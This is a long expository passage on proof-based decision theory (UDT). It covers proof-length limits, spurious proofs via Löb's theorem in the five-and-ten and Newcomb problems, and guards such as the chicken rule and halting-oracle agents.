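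2. The agent takes the action listed with u. Since T is sound, the agent receives the payoff it proved for that action, so U() returns u.
3. No action brings more than u*, so u is at most u*.
4. The agent therefore receives exactly u*.

The agent also cannot prove which action it will take within its limit. A refutation of "A() = 2" with fewer than about k symbols would again put a billion on the list. A proof of "A() = 1" that short would refute "A() = 2" in a few more steps, so T has no such proof. A comment under *Controlling Constant Programs* noted that such an agent cannot prove its own action "except possibly at the maximum proof length".

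This puzzled some of Slepnev's readers, because an agent with 1,000,000 and 1,000 on its list will obviously take one box. That prediction assumes that the search finds no higher payoff, and an inconsistent theory would prove higher payoffs too. T cannot prove Con(T), and although it can prove the finite statement Con_T(k), the bound above implies that a proof of the agent's action that uses this statement is longer than k.

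The protection also depends on the agent acting on its own proofs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that tries outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that PA proves would lead to the outcome being tried. They apply it to a different program, which always returns Low, in a world where High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1. PA easily proves that this program does not return Med, and therefore that if it did, the payoff would be 3. If the search checks Med before High, it reports Med as the best action. This creates no contradiction, because the program still returns Low.

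### When the intended proof is too long

Suppose the world program has "box2 = g()" in place of "box2 = 1000000", where g() is a long computation that eventually returns 1,000,000, and the shortest proof that it does has more than k symbols. The simpler argument now fails at its first step. The largest payoff on the agent's list is 1,000, so it takes both boxes and gets 999,000 less than it could have.

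Slepnev's argument about two conflicting payoffs fails as well. The statement "If A() = 1, then U() = 0" is now true because the agent does not take action 1. If the agent proves it, the list contains no other payoff for action 1 that would contradict it.

In the discussion under Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), a reader argued that spurious proofs never matter, because they concern only actions that the agent rejects. A respondent answered that the rejected action may be the best one, as in the five-and-ten problem. The reader then observed that a search with a large enough limit would also find that action's true payoff, and the respondent agreed that such proofs "kill" the spurious ones.

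When an agent completes its search, its loss comes entirely from the missing proof. Deleting every spurious sentence from its list would not change its choice, because it never acts on one. An agent that stops early might act on a spurious sentence, since Löb's theorem can supply a short spurious proof that ends the search before the agent finds the intended one.

### How the choice changes with the limit

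Consider a world with three actions that pay 5, 7 and 10.

```
U():
    if A() = 1: return 5
    if A() = 2: return f()
    if A() = 3: return g()
```

Here f() returns 7 and g() returns 10, each after a long computation. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes the same device, in which extra computation in one branch lengthens the intended proof for that branch but barely changes the length of other proofs. Suppose the intended proofs have 100, 10^4 and 10^8 symbols, and the agent finds no other proof of a higher payoff.

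| Limit k | Payoffs on the list | Action | Payoff received |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 100 | none | default | depends on the default |
| 100 to 9,999 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10^4 to just under 10^8 | 5 and 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 10^8 and above | 5, 7 and 10 | 3 | 10 |

An unexpected short proof of a higher payoff could only help, because the agent always receives the largest payoff on its list.

In the first row, the agent finds no proofs, so it needs a default action. When a reader asked about this case, the reply was that the agent might act at random or return zero. Soares and Fallenstein's version returns the first action in its list. If the default here were action 3, the agent would receive 10 with a limit of 50 and only 5 with a limit of 100. A longer search can therefore make the agent worse off, but only by replacing a lucky default with an action whose payoff it has proved.

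Raising the limit k above 10^8 changes nothing. More generally, if the length of the intended proof for the best action does not depend on k, the agent receives the best payoff at every limit from that length upwards. If only one action brings that payoff, the agent chooses it at all of those limits. An agent that takes the ten at k because of an intended proof will also take it at 2k if nothing better is available, but an agent that takes the ten by default may not.

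The condition about k matters because the limit is part of the agent's code. A commenter under Nesov's post pointed out that raising the limit could change the lengths of proofs about the agent, and Nesov agreed that it could. The intended proofs in the table use A() only as a name, without reasoning about its code. At most, k has to appear in code quoted in the proofs, which takes about log k digits.

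Newcomb's problem with agent2() can behave differently. Suppose that agent2() is a scrambled copy of the agent, with the same limit k, and that T can prove the two equal only by tracing both runs. Each run checks every string of up to k symbols, so the trace is always far longer than k. Raising k then lengthens the intended proofs by more than it raises the limit, and there may be no threshold above which the agent settles on the better action.

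### No program can calculate a sufficient limit

A limit k is sufficient for a world if the agent with that limit receives the best payoff that any action would bring. In the example above, any k of at least 10^8 is sufficient. A designer would like to compute a sufficient k from a world's source code, with the agent's limit left blank. A standard reduction from the halting problem shows that no program can do this for every world, even if it only has to be right about worlds that halt whatever the agent does.

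Suppose that a program R always returns a number, and that this number is a sufficient limit for every such world. Take any program P without inputs, and build this world:

```
U():
    if A() = 1: return 1
    run P
    return 2
```

The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and its default is action 1.

1. Give this code to R, and run the agent with the limit k that R returns. Both computations end.
2. If P halts, the world halts under either action, so k is sufficient. The agent receives 2, which means that it takes action 2.
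3. If P never halts, the agent takes action 1. It would take action 2 only if it had proved "if A() = 2, then U() = u" for some u. Since T is sound, U() would then return u, but it would in fact be running P forever.
4. The agent's action therefore reveals whether P halts. No program can determine this for every P, so R does not exist.

The proof doesn't exclude a rule that sometimes runs forever. If every use of the agent in the world is a visible call to A(), a program can replace those calls with each action in turn, run the world, count the steps, and calculate the length of a proof that traces the run. But these runs already produce every payoff, so the agent no longer needs to search for proofs.

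A sufficient limit can exist even if no program can compute it. There are only finitely many theorems of a given length, so their shortest proofs cannot be arbitrarily long. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) bounds the length of these proofs using the Busy Beaver function, which no program can compute. So for worlds whose intended proofs do not depend on k, a single limit suffices for all source codes of at most n symbols. By the reduction above, that limit grows faster than any computable function of n.

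### Is the ranking at a fixed limit a preference?

Decision theorists usually require preferences to be complete, meaning that they rank any two options, and transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. They often also require that adding an option nobody would choose should not change the choice among the others. Slepnev does not test the agent against these standards in the post, but small examples are enough to show whether it meets each one.

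The ranking is incomplete. At k = 1,000 in the world with payoffs of 5, 7 and 10, the agent has proved a payoff only for action 1, so it has no grounds for ranking action 3 above action 2. A convention could place all actions without a proved payoff at the bottom, but actions 2 and 3 would then tie only because the agent knows neither payoff.

The agent also misses information because it looks only for proofs of exact payoffs. If the exact payoff of action 3 takes too long to derive, the agent ignores even a short proof that it would be at least 10. Even with exact payoffs, the agent may not be able to tell which is highest. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012), whose title uses Slepnev's forum name, points out that choosing the highest payoff assumes that the agent can decide which of two payoffs is larger. This holds for whole numbers and fractions but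 may not hold for real numbers. If two programs print the digits of two payoffs and the digits have agreed so far, the agent may never learn whether they differ later.

A comment under Slepnev's post suggested a way to fill the gaps. The agent would prove sentences of the form "if X and A() = a, then U() = u", where X is an unproved assumption, and give each payoff a weight that falls with the length of X. Slepnev replied that X could be a falsehood. Every payoff follows from a short falsehood, so the weighted total for any action could be arbitrarily high.

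Within a single world, the agent's ranking is transitive wherever it exists, because the agent compares numbers. At k = 10^8, it ranks 10 above 7, 7 above 5, and 10 above 5. Choices across several worlds can still form a cycle, even if each action has the same payoff wherever it appears. For example, an agent with k = 1,000 might be offered the same three actions in pairs, each pair in a separate program. If the payoffs of 5 for action 1 and 7 for action 2 are written directly in the program, the agent chooses action 2 over action 1. If the payoffs of 7 for action 2 and 10 for action 3 are written directly, it chooses action 3 over action 2. But if the program contains the 5 directly and calculates the 10 through g(), the agent chooses action 1 over action 3.

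The number of actions a world offers can also affect the agent's choice, because more actions make the world's program longer, and a longer program needs longer proofs. Slepnev remarked in 2012 that a proof about a world is likely to be longer than the world's source code, since the proof has to include the statement being proved. Suppose that k is 1,000 and that a world offers two actions. The first line of its program returns 5 for action 1, and the intended proof of this is 300 symbols long. The last line returns 10 for action 2, and the intended proof is 600 symbols long. The agent takes action 2.

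Next, we insert twenty lines between them, each offering a new action that pays nothing. We assume that each line adds 20 symbols to every proof that quotes the program, and another 20 to the proof for action 2, which has to show that the line does not apply. The proof for action 1 grows to 700 symbols and the proof for action 2 to 1,400. The added lines make the agent switch to action 1, even though it would never choose any of the new actions.

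These defects disappear at a high enough limit. For any finite collection of worlds whose intended proofs do not depend on k, some limit covers all the proofs. At that limit and above, the agent's choices follow the order of the actual payoffs, which is complete, transitive and unaffected by the menu.

### Preference as a fixed program

Nesov's *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010) identifies an agent's preference with the axioms that define its utility, rather than with its choices. The agent reasons in a theory with two special constants, A for the action it actually takes and U for the utility that actually results. The agent's own code provides the axioms that define A. The axioms that define U may transcribe a world program, but they can also define U in any other way.

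The definition of U need not mention the agent. Most of the decision problem is working out how U depends on A, which the agent does by proving conditionals of the form "if A = a, then U = u". Once the agent has proved a conditional for the action it takes, the conditionals and the definition of A together determine the value of U, so they can replace the original definition of U. If the agent has a conditional for every action, the conditionals amount to a utility function, a table that assigns one payoff to each action. Nesov shows that the table is unique, because two tables that disagreed about an action would give it contradictory consequences.

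On this account, the agent with payoffs of 5, 7 and 10 has, by definition, the same preference at every limit. Nesov distinguishes between what is true, what the theory proves, and what the agent proves before it has to stop. Only the last varies with k, so the changes of choice in the table come from changes in what the agent has managed to derive from its preference. However, nobody can infer such a preference from the agent's choices. At k = 1,000, the agent takes action 1 whether the third branch pays 10 or 3, as long as the proof is too long for it to find.

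A commenter under Slepnev's post objected to identifying preference with a program and thought the function it computes would be a better candidate. Many programs compute the same function, and an agent with finite resources may prove things about one that it cannot prove about another. The reply was that a world program takes no input, so it defines a single constant, and that how the program defines the constant matters, not which constant it is. Nesov likewise writes that the details of the definitions matter, "not only what they define".

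The reply is right about programs that merely return the same value. When the agent takes one box, the world program for Newcomb's problem returns 1,000,000, and so does the one-line program "return 1000000". The agent's action affects the result of the first program but not the second, so the agent should not treat them alike. Slepnev made the same point in 2012.

But the commenter meant a stricter kind of equivalence, between programs that would return the same payoff for each output of the agent. "Return 10" and "return g()" are equivalent in this sense, and an agent with a limit of 1,000 still treats them differently, so the objection succeeds against the agent with a limit, even if it does not refute Nesov's definition. If T proves two worlds equivalent, the agent can carry its conclusions from one to the other, but the length of the equivalence proof also counts towards k.

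By the end of 2011 Slepnev was dissatisfied with the limit. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), based on an idea Slepnev developed with Nesov, calls it "a magic constant in the code" that the world program alone does not determine. The reduction from the halting problem supports this complaint, since it shows that no program that always gives an answer can compute a sufficient limit. Simply removing the limit would not have worked, because an agent that searched until it had proved some payoff for each action might find a spurious proof first, stop, and make the proof's conclusion true by acting on it. The new agent instead consulted an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a sentence has a proof of any length. This removed the limit k from the code, but which action counted as best still depended on the theory in which the agent looked for proofs.

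## How a misleading proof can come first, 2012

The 2010 agent finishes its search before it chooses, so spurious proofs cannot harm it as long as the intended proofs fit within its limit. An agent that stopped at the first adequate proof would do much less work, but it would act on that proof even if it were spurious. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (March 2012), Slepnev credited Fallenstein with first noticing this danger and gave the formal example that Nesov and another reader had asked for.

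### The derivation, line by line

Demski and Garrabrant describe a simpler agent with the same fault. In the five-and-ten world, it searches, up to some limit k, for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

Since the five is not in fact better, we might expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten. If k is large enough, it takes the five. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, sets out the derivation in six lines, each of which is supposed to be a theorem of the agent's theory T. With the limit k written in, they are:

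1. If A() = 5, then U() = 5. This follows from the world program alone.
2. If A() = 5, then "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true. A() returns only one value, so the premise "A() = 10" is false and the conditional is vacuously true.
3. If P has a proof of at most k symbols, then A() = 5. This follows from the agent's code, and **it requires T to know the search order**, or at least to know that no other proof can make the agent return 10 first.
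4. If P has a proof of at most k symbols, then P is true. Line 3 gives A() = 5, from which lines 1 and 2 give the two halves of P. **This line depends on the search order through line 3.**
5. P. Löb's theorem gives this from line 4, so **it also depends on the search order**.
6. A() = 5. T has now proved P, so it can also prove that P has a proof, and **line 3 applies again**.

Line 3 holds for Demski and Garrabrant's agent because only one kind of proof can end its search. The intended proof, that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10, has x smaller than y, so the agent discards it and continues. T therefore does not need to prove which proof comes first. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making 10 the default and 5 the response to a proof. If 5 were the default and a proof in favour of the ten made the agent return 10, the intended proof would be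 enough to make the agent take the ten.

Line 5 requires more than the ordinary form of Löb's theorem, which guarantees that P has a proof but not that the proof has at most k symbols. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* uses a bounded form of the theorem for programs that cooperate when they find a proof of cooperation, and the same reasoning applies here. Line 4 has a short proof for every k, because T can prove what the agent does with a proof of P without tracing the search. The bounded theorem then implies that, for k above some threshold, P has a proof of at most k symbols. The theorem requires that T can verify a proof of ℓ symbols with a further proof whose length is polynomial in ℓ.

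The agent therefore takes the ten when its limit is too small to reach any proof of this kind, and takes the five at every limit above the threshold. Further searching doesn't correct the mistake, because even if the agent also finds the intended proof, the two proofs together show only that it does not take the ten, which is true.

### Slepnev's proof searcher

Slepnev's construction separates the agent from the proof search. The agent receives a proof from outside, checks it, and takes an action if the proof validly shows that action is best. In a first attempt, the agent was A(P), which took the proof P as input. This could not work because P would have to contain statements about A(P), and so a copy of itself. Slepnev then added a program Q that generates the proof, so that the proof can refer to itself by the short name Q().

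```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    else:          return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
       "if A(Q()) = a then U() = u,
        and if A(Q()) ≠ a then U() ≤ u":
        return a
    else: decide in some other way
```

Action 1 yields a utility of 5 and any other action yields 10. Let X be the sentence "if A(Q()) = 1 then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 1 then U() ≤ 5", which implies that action 1, the worse action, is the best choice. Q goes through all possible proofs in T and returns the first proof of X it finds. X and Q refer to each other, which quining makes possible.

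Q has no limit, so it would run forever if X had no proof. Löb's theorem shows that X has one:

1. Suppose that X has a proof. Q lists every proof, so it eventually reaches a proof of X and returns it.
2. The agent checks this proof, finds it valid, and returns 1.
3. The world program then returns 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half begins "if A(Q()) ≠ 1", which is now false, so that half is vacuously true.
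4. T can carry out steps 1 to 3 by reading the three programs, so T proves "if X is provable, then X".
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves X.

Q therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent takes the 5. Line 3 of the earlier derivation is not a problem here, because Q cannot stop early at a proof of anything else.

The proof contains no error, so checking it more strictly would not help the agent. X is true and misleads the agent only about the action the agent rejects.

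The same method can make the agent do even worse. Suppose we add a third action that pays 0, and rewrite Q to look for a proof that action 3 brings 0 and every other action brings at most 0. If such a proof exists, the agent takes action 3 and receives 0, which makes the proved statement true, so the proof exists by Löb's theorem, as before. Q can lead the agent to take any action, though the payoff it proves for that action must be correct. Nesov commented that such a device "can argue you into doing anything at all".

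Running Q takes exponential time. Slepnev tried and failed to construct a program that would instead write the proof out directly by following the steps of Löb's theorem, and asked whether this was possible. It is difficult because step 1 relies on Q finding a proof of X if one exists. A program that prints a fixed text has this property only if the text is already a valid proof, so the text would have to establish its own validity. A commenter sketched a program that joined three pieces of proof, but nobody in the discussion confirmed that it worked.

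### A long calculation in the better branch

Q is a hostile program, but Slepnev warned that a designer might build a badly behaved searcher by accident. The example adds a long and complicated calculation to the branch that pays 10:

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    else:
        run a long calculation
        return 10
```

The intended proof that action 2 is best now has to show that the calculation ends, since otherwise U() might never return. The spurious proof needs only the line that returns 5 and the fact that the agent takes action 1. If it has to quote the world program, the extra code makes it slightly longer, but the code's running time does not affect its length.

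The calculation must also be hard to reason about. If it only counted to a billion, a short proof by induction could show that it ends. For the table below, we assume that the shortest proof in T that the calculation ends follows it step by step, at 100 symbols per step. We also assume that, without the calculation, the intended proof has 2,000 symbols and the spurious proof has 50,000, and that quoting the calculation's code adds 1,000 symbols to each.

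| Steps in the calculation | Intended proof for action 2 | Spurious proof for action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| no calculation | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 103,000 | 51,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 100 million | 51,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 100 billion | 51,000 |

On these figures, the spurious proof is shorter once the calculation has more than 480 steps. The 50,000 is a guess, because nobody has worked out how many symbols such a proof needs in a standard theory. For the related problem of programs that cooperate by Löb's theorem, *Math for AI safety* suggests, as a first experiment, running two small agents in a weak theory and recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

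In Slepnev's example, as in the speed-up theorems, a sentence is true and provable, but its shortest proof is so long that a search is unlikely to reach it. Here that sentence is "Action 2 brings 10", which is the fact the agent needs. The example differs from a speed-up theorem in that it compares proofs of two sentences in one theory, rather than proofs of one sentence in two theories. It also doesn't need anything as extreme as a speed-up beyond every computable factor, since a calculation of a thousand steps is enough.

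In a variant that is not in Slepnev's post, the calculation lists every PA proof of at most m = 2^1000 symbols, and the branch returns 10 if none of them ends in a contradiction and 0 otherwise. An intended proof that action 2 brings 10 must then establish Con_PA(m). By Friedman's lower bound, this takes at least m^ε symbols in PA, while a proof in PA + Con(PA) needs only thousands. The spurious proof still doesn't use the branch, so it should have about the same length in both theories. Which proof is shorter can therefore depend on the agent's axioms.

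Slepnev ended the post with the reverse case, in which the long branch returns 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is now the better choice, and the agent takes it, but possibly still because of the spurious proof. X now also has an intended proof, which completes the long calculation to show that the other branch returns 0. The short, spurious proof instead derives X from the agent's own choice, as it did when the branch returned 10. Apart from the quoted code, the spurious proofs in the two cases can be identical. A designer who tested the agent only on cases like this one would see it choose correctly every time.

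### Would an ordinary search find such a proof?

Nesov pointed out that Q differs from a normal search, which accepts any adequate proof, only in ignoring the intended proofs. Nesov called this policy "motivated skepticism". The question is whether a search without this filter could still reach a spurious proof first.

A misleading proof can come first if the agent considers its actions one at a time. Slepnev gave the example of a designer who innocently has the agent start with the actions that are likely to have shorter proofs. The post does not work through this case, but the bounded form of Löb's theorem covers a simple version. Suppose the agent first searches all proofs of up to k symbols for one that shows action 1 is best, and returns 1 if it finds one. If it finds none, it searches for a proof that action 2 is best, again up to k symbols. If neither search succeeds, it returns 2.

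X is now the same sentence as before, with A() in place of A(Q()). If X has a proof of at most k symbols, the agent finds a proof in favour of action 1 before it considers action 2. It then returns 1 and receives 5, which makes X true. T has a short proof of this implication, based on the agent's code, so for every sufficiently large k, X has a proof within the limit and the agent receives 5.

This agent has no filter against intended proofs, and it can choose the worse action even without the long calculation, which only gives the designer a reason to put action 1 first. In the first row of the table, there is no calculation. At k = 10,000, the agent finds no proof for action 1, then finds the intended proof for action 2 and takes action 2. At k = 100,000, it finds the spurious proof of 50,000 symbols first and takes action 1. It gets 5 less than it did with the smaller limit, and raising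 the limit again does not help. An agent that searched exhaustively would have taken the 10 with either limit.

An agent that examines proofs in order of length, and acts on the first adequate proof it finds for any action, is harder to analyse. Demski and Garrabrant agree that it takes the ten in the plain five-and-ten problem, where the intended proof is very short. A commenter under *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* also expected the correct proof to come first in simple cases, but thought a spurious one would become more likely as the world became more complicated. Demski and Garrabrant make the stronger claim that if we replace the world with an equivalent one that is harder to predict, the shortest proof will bypass the complicated part and be spurious.

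They give no derivation for this agent, and the six lines above do not supply one, because line 3 fails. Even if P has a proof, the agent may find a proof in favour of the ten first, and then it takes the ten. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* raises this objection. T would have to prove that no conflicting proof comes first. One way would be to prove that no provable sentence has a shorter disproof, but that would imply that T is consistent, which T cannot prove. The post also considers an agent that searches only for a proof of P. Line 3 then holds, but such an agent can never take the ten, so its failure is unsurprising. A reply to the post defended the problem as a test for decision procedures in general, while agreeing that the breakdown is "not at all inevitable".

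Checking the earlier proofs one by one does not repair line 3 either. Suppose the shortest proof of P has s symbols and relies on line 3. It must then show that no proof shorter than s symbols would make the agent take the ten. Listing all the shorter candidates would take far more than s symbols, so T would need a shorter way to rule them out. A spurious proof may still come first, but the usual derivation does not establish that it will. In *UDT with known search order*, Benson-Tilsen showed that knowing the search order can make such agents predictable when that order is simple.

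In 2012, a reader asked Slepnev whether a hostile world program could guarantee that a length-ordered search would find a particular spurious proof first, and Slepnev did not know. A commenter then tried to write such a program. In one version, the program searched for a proof of the sentence S, "action 1 brings 5 and anything else brings at most 5". If it found one, it set its payoffs to make S true. Slepnev objected that T could not easily prove "if S is provable, then S", because the agent might find a different proof earlier.

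The commenter next had the world contradict any competing sentence that it proved first. If the sentence assigned u to action a, the world would return u − 1 for that action and u + 1 for any other. A sound theory could not prove such a sentence, but Slepnev pointed out that the agent cannot assume that its own theory is sound. In another version, the world looked for a proof of S first. Löb's theorem now applied, but the world returned 5 for action 1 and 0 for everything else, for every agent. So action 1 was the best choice, and the commenter conceded that this attempt had failed.

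In a further attempt, the world used a stronger theory than the agent. The agent searched for proofs in PA, while the world searched in PA + Con(PA), up to a very large limit, for a proof that the agent takes action 1. If the world found one, action 1 yielded 5 and any other action yielded 0. Otherwise, action 2 yielded 10. The commenter used Löb's theorem to argue that the agent takes action 1, although an agent that simply took action 2 would receive 10. Slepnev questioned the step assuming that a sentence recommending action 1 rules out any sentence recommending another action. If the agent took action 2 and received 0, both kinds of sentence would be true. Nobody in the discussion answered this objection, although at least one writer on the forum treated the result as proved.

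Slepnev left a similar question open in *A model of UDT without proof limits*, also from March 2012. The agent in that post fails when spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than intended ones. Slepnev thought somebody could probably construct a world with this property, but had not found one.

Another commenter doubted that the problem could affect a physical agent, because no physical device is perfectly deterministic. If the agent had a small chance of taking any action at random, it could never prove that it would not take the better one, and the misleading conditionals depend on that proof. Slepnev replied that such an agent would have to compare expected payoffs instead of logical conditionals, which causes trouble in Newcomb's problem. If the prediction and the choice share one source of randomness, the problem's description already specifies where the agent's copy is. If the sources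 are independent, a random change in the choice gives no information about the prediction, and the agent still has to work out how the two are logically connected. Demski and Garrabrant add that uncertainty about the world often doesn't block the derivation, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%.

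## Guarding against misleading proofs, 2011 to 2015

### The chicken rule

A spurious proof about an action holds only because the agent does not take that action. In April 2011 Nesov found a rule that exploits this, and later quoted it in a comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks, for each action a, whether its theory T proves "A() ≠ a", and if so takes a at once. Slepnev described this as playing chicken with the universe, and it became known as the chicken rule.

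The rule commits the agent to any action, however bad, that the agent can prove it will avoid, but it never applies if T is sound. Suppose T proved "A() ≠ a" for one or more actions. The agent would take the first such action it came to, so T would have proved something false. A sound theory proves nothing false, so T proves no such sentence.

T therefore cannot prove two different payoffs for the same action, since together they would refute "A() = a". So if T proves the intended payoff for an action, it cannot also prove a different one.

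In the first version of this argument, Slepnev concluded that T would be inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that the argument shows only that T would be unsound. The difference matters for theories such as PA + not-Con(PA), which is consistent but false. This theory proves that it proves everything, including "A() ≠ 1", where action 1 is the first that the agent checks. It therefore proves that the agent takes action 1, and hence that the agent does not take action 2. In fact the theory has no proof of "A() ≠ 1". If it had one, the agent would take action 1, the theory would prove that too, and it would be inconsistent. So the agent's first check fails, its second succeeds, and it takes action 2 whatever the payoffs are. Commenters under Slepnev's post derived the general result that a consistent theory cannot prove that the agent does not take the first action checked, but can prove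 this about the second action if it proves its own inconsistency.

### The agent with a halting oracle

Slepnev's agent of late 2011 combined the chicken rule with a halting oracle, which it asks only whether a search through all the proofs in T would ever reach a given sentence. It acts in three steps:

1. If T proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u for which T proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has no such proof, give up. (Slepnev's wording was "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".)
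3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

In Newcomb's problem, T proves the two intended payoffs from the world program alone. By the argument above, a sound T proves no others, so the agent takes one box. The order of the proof search no longer matters, because T proves only one payoff for each action.

If an ordinary program halts, PA can prove its output by tracing the run. T cannot prove what this agent does because the agent uses an oracle, which in Slepnev's words puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach". To follow the agent past step 1, T would have to prove that it has no proof of certain sentences. Any such result implies that T is consistent, so T would be proving its own consistency, which a consistent T cannot do. Someone who accepts that PA is sound can still prove, in ordinary set theory, that an agent using PA takes one box.

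Slepnev saw the main gain as a definition of the best action that did not mention a limit on proof length. If T proves that an action is optimal, the agent always returns it. Optimality is therefore relative to T, and the definition does not cover worlds where T cannot determine some action's payoff. A reader suggested counting such payoffs as zero. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was reluctant to call the result optimal, because such worlds often arise in games between dissimilar agents.

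Nesov at first thought the rule solved a larger problem. If T refutes no action, then T + "A() = a" is consistent for every a, which gives a consistent description of what would follow from each choice. Nesov later found this less interesting than expected, because replacing the agent with an equivalent program that T cannot analyse has the same effect, and anyone who can make that replacement throughout the world program must already know where the agent's copies are.

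### A guard without an oracle

A program that can run has to stop looking for refutations at some point. In March 2012 Nesov described a finite form of the rule. If the intended proofs have at most L symbols, it is enough to search for refutations of up to slightly more than 2L symbols, because proofs of two conflicting payoffs combine into a refutation of about that length. The designer has to know L in advance.

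*Threatening to do the impossible* (2023), which rediscovered the rule, avoids this by examining proofs in order of length. For each action, the agent searches for a proof of a payoff and a refutation of the action at the same time. If it finds a payoff proof of length n, the action has no refutation of n symbols or fewer. PA only needs to be consistent, because the agent is an ordinary halting program. If the agent took an action that PA had refuted, PA could also trace the run and prove that the agent took it, which would be a contradiction. But the search only rules out refutations up to the length of the payoff proof, so the agent can still accept a spurious proof that is shorter than every refutation.

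Slepnev's agent of March 2012 extends the guard far beyond the proofs it has found:

1. Search for proofs of "if A() = a, then U() = u" until there is at least one for every action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found. Search for proofs of "A() ≠ a" shorter than f(L) = 10^L, and return a if one turns up.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest payoff found in step 1.

Slepnev argued that this agent takes action 2 in a simple world where action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10. Suppose step 1 produces the spurious proof that action 2 yields 0. A proof has to state what it proves, so L is probably larger than the length of the world's source code. If that code has 200 symbols, the guard would cover every refutation of fewer than 10^200 symbols. In a world this simple, 10^L symbols are then enough to prove that action 2 yields 10, and to refute "A() = 2" because action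 2 cannot yield both 0 and 10. The guard finds this refutation, so the agent takes action 2, although T has proved that it does not. This cannot happen if T is sound, so step 1 never produces the spurious proof.

In general, if a spurious proof has at most L symbols and the intended proof has ℓ, the refutation has at most L + ℓ symbols plus a small constant. The spurious proof can exist only if this sum is at least 10^L. Slepnev admitted this exception, in which spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than intended ones. Lengthening one branch of the world was enough to mislead the simpler agents of 2012, but it has little effect here. A spurious proof of 50,000 symbols would be possible only if the intended proof had about 10^50,000 symbols.

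A reader asked why f had to grow so fast, since f(L) = L + 1 seemed sufficient. Nesov answered that with L + 1, two conflicting payoffs could have proofs of L and L + 10 symbols, and the shorter proof would be no more natural than the longer one. With a faster-growing f, the agent takes the first argument it finds and then "actively defend[s] it against any close competition". Slepnev thought L + 1 would probably work in practice, and that the faster growth mainly provided reassurance and made the agent easier to analyse.

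### What a Löbian argument would have to prove

Slepnev had not found a world where the exception occurs. An obvious candidate is a world where action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10 after a calculation so long that the intended proof has far more than 10^L symbols. The guard then cannot reach the refutation that protects simpler worlds. The question is whether Löb's theorem supplies a spurious proof of at most L symbols. The following argument is only a sketch, not a proof, and does not appear in the 2012 discussion.

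Let Q be the sentence "if A() = 2, then U() = 0". The usual derivation starts from the assumption that Q has a short proof. The agent would then take action 1, which would make Q vacuously true.

1. Suppose that Q has a proof of at most L symbols and that step 1 of the agent's program finds it. The agent now prefers action 1, but it still has to run the guard.
2. If the guard finds a proof of "A() ≠ 2", the agent takes action 2 and receives 10, which makes Q false. The derivation therefore has to show that this does not happen. Let N be the sentence "no proof of 'A() ≠ 2' has fewer than 10^L symbols".
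3. Everything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of a contradiction in T becomes a proof of "A() ≠ 2" with the addition of a few symbols, say c. Hence N implies that T has no contradiction shorter than 10^L − c, which is a finite consistency statement.
4. By Friedman's lower bound, which *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) states for PA itself, T needs at least about (10^L)^ε symbols to prove this. If ε were 1/10 and L were 1,000, that would be 10^100 symbols. The whole proof of Q is supposed to fit in 1,000.

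The argument still has a gap, because the derivation has to establish N only on the assumption that Q has a short proof, and that conditional might have a shorter proof than N itself. But if Q has a proof of at most L symbols, T can verify this with a proof whose length is polynomial in L, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* requires for its bounded form of Löb's theorem. Adding that verification to a proof of the conditional gives a proof of N. If the conditional had a short proof, N would therefore have a proof of length polynomial in L, which is below 10^(εL) once L is large.

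So the usual Löbian argument fails against this agent, at least for large L. This also follows directly from the guard, because the argument relies on a proof of "A() ≠ 2", and the guard finds that proof if it has fewer than 10^L symbols.

On this reasoning, the obstacle depends on f growing quickly. If f(L) were L + 1, Friedman's bound would give a minimum of only about L^ε symbols, which is less than L, and the obstacle would disappear. A high enough fixed power of L would preserve the obstacle, and 10^L eventually exceeds every such power.

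The agent must also use the same theory for both searches. By Pudlák's upper bound, T can prove the finite consistency statement, but only with a proof far too long for step 1. T + Con(T) has a very short proof of it. If the agent searched for payoffs in T + Con(T) but kept the guard in T, the stronger theory could have a short proof that the guard never finds anything. If the guard found a proof of "A() ≠ 2", the agent would take action 2, T could trace the run and prove "A() = 2", and T would be inconsistent, contradicting Con(T). The speed-up between the two theories would therefore remove the protection that long proofs give the agent, though the derivation would still have to deal with the order of the search.

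This remains a sketch for two reasons. It does not specify how large L must be, and *Math for AI safety* lists the exact overhead of the bounded theorem as an open problem. More seriously, it covers only derivations that reach Q by showing that the agent takes action 1, but Q could be proved in another way.

### Which payoff the agent tests first

In 2014, Benson-Tilsen examined an agent that has an oracle but no chicken rule. For each action, the agent asks the oracle about possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one that PA proves for that action. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff, breaking ties in favor of the higher-numbered action. Benson-Tilsen assumes that PA proves the true payoff of every action and that the world responds only to what the agent does, not to how its code reaches that choice.

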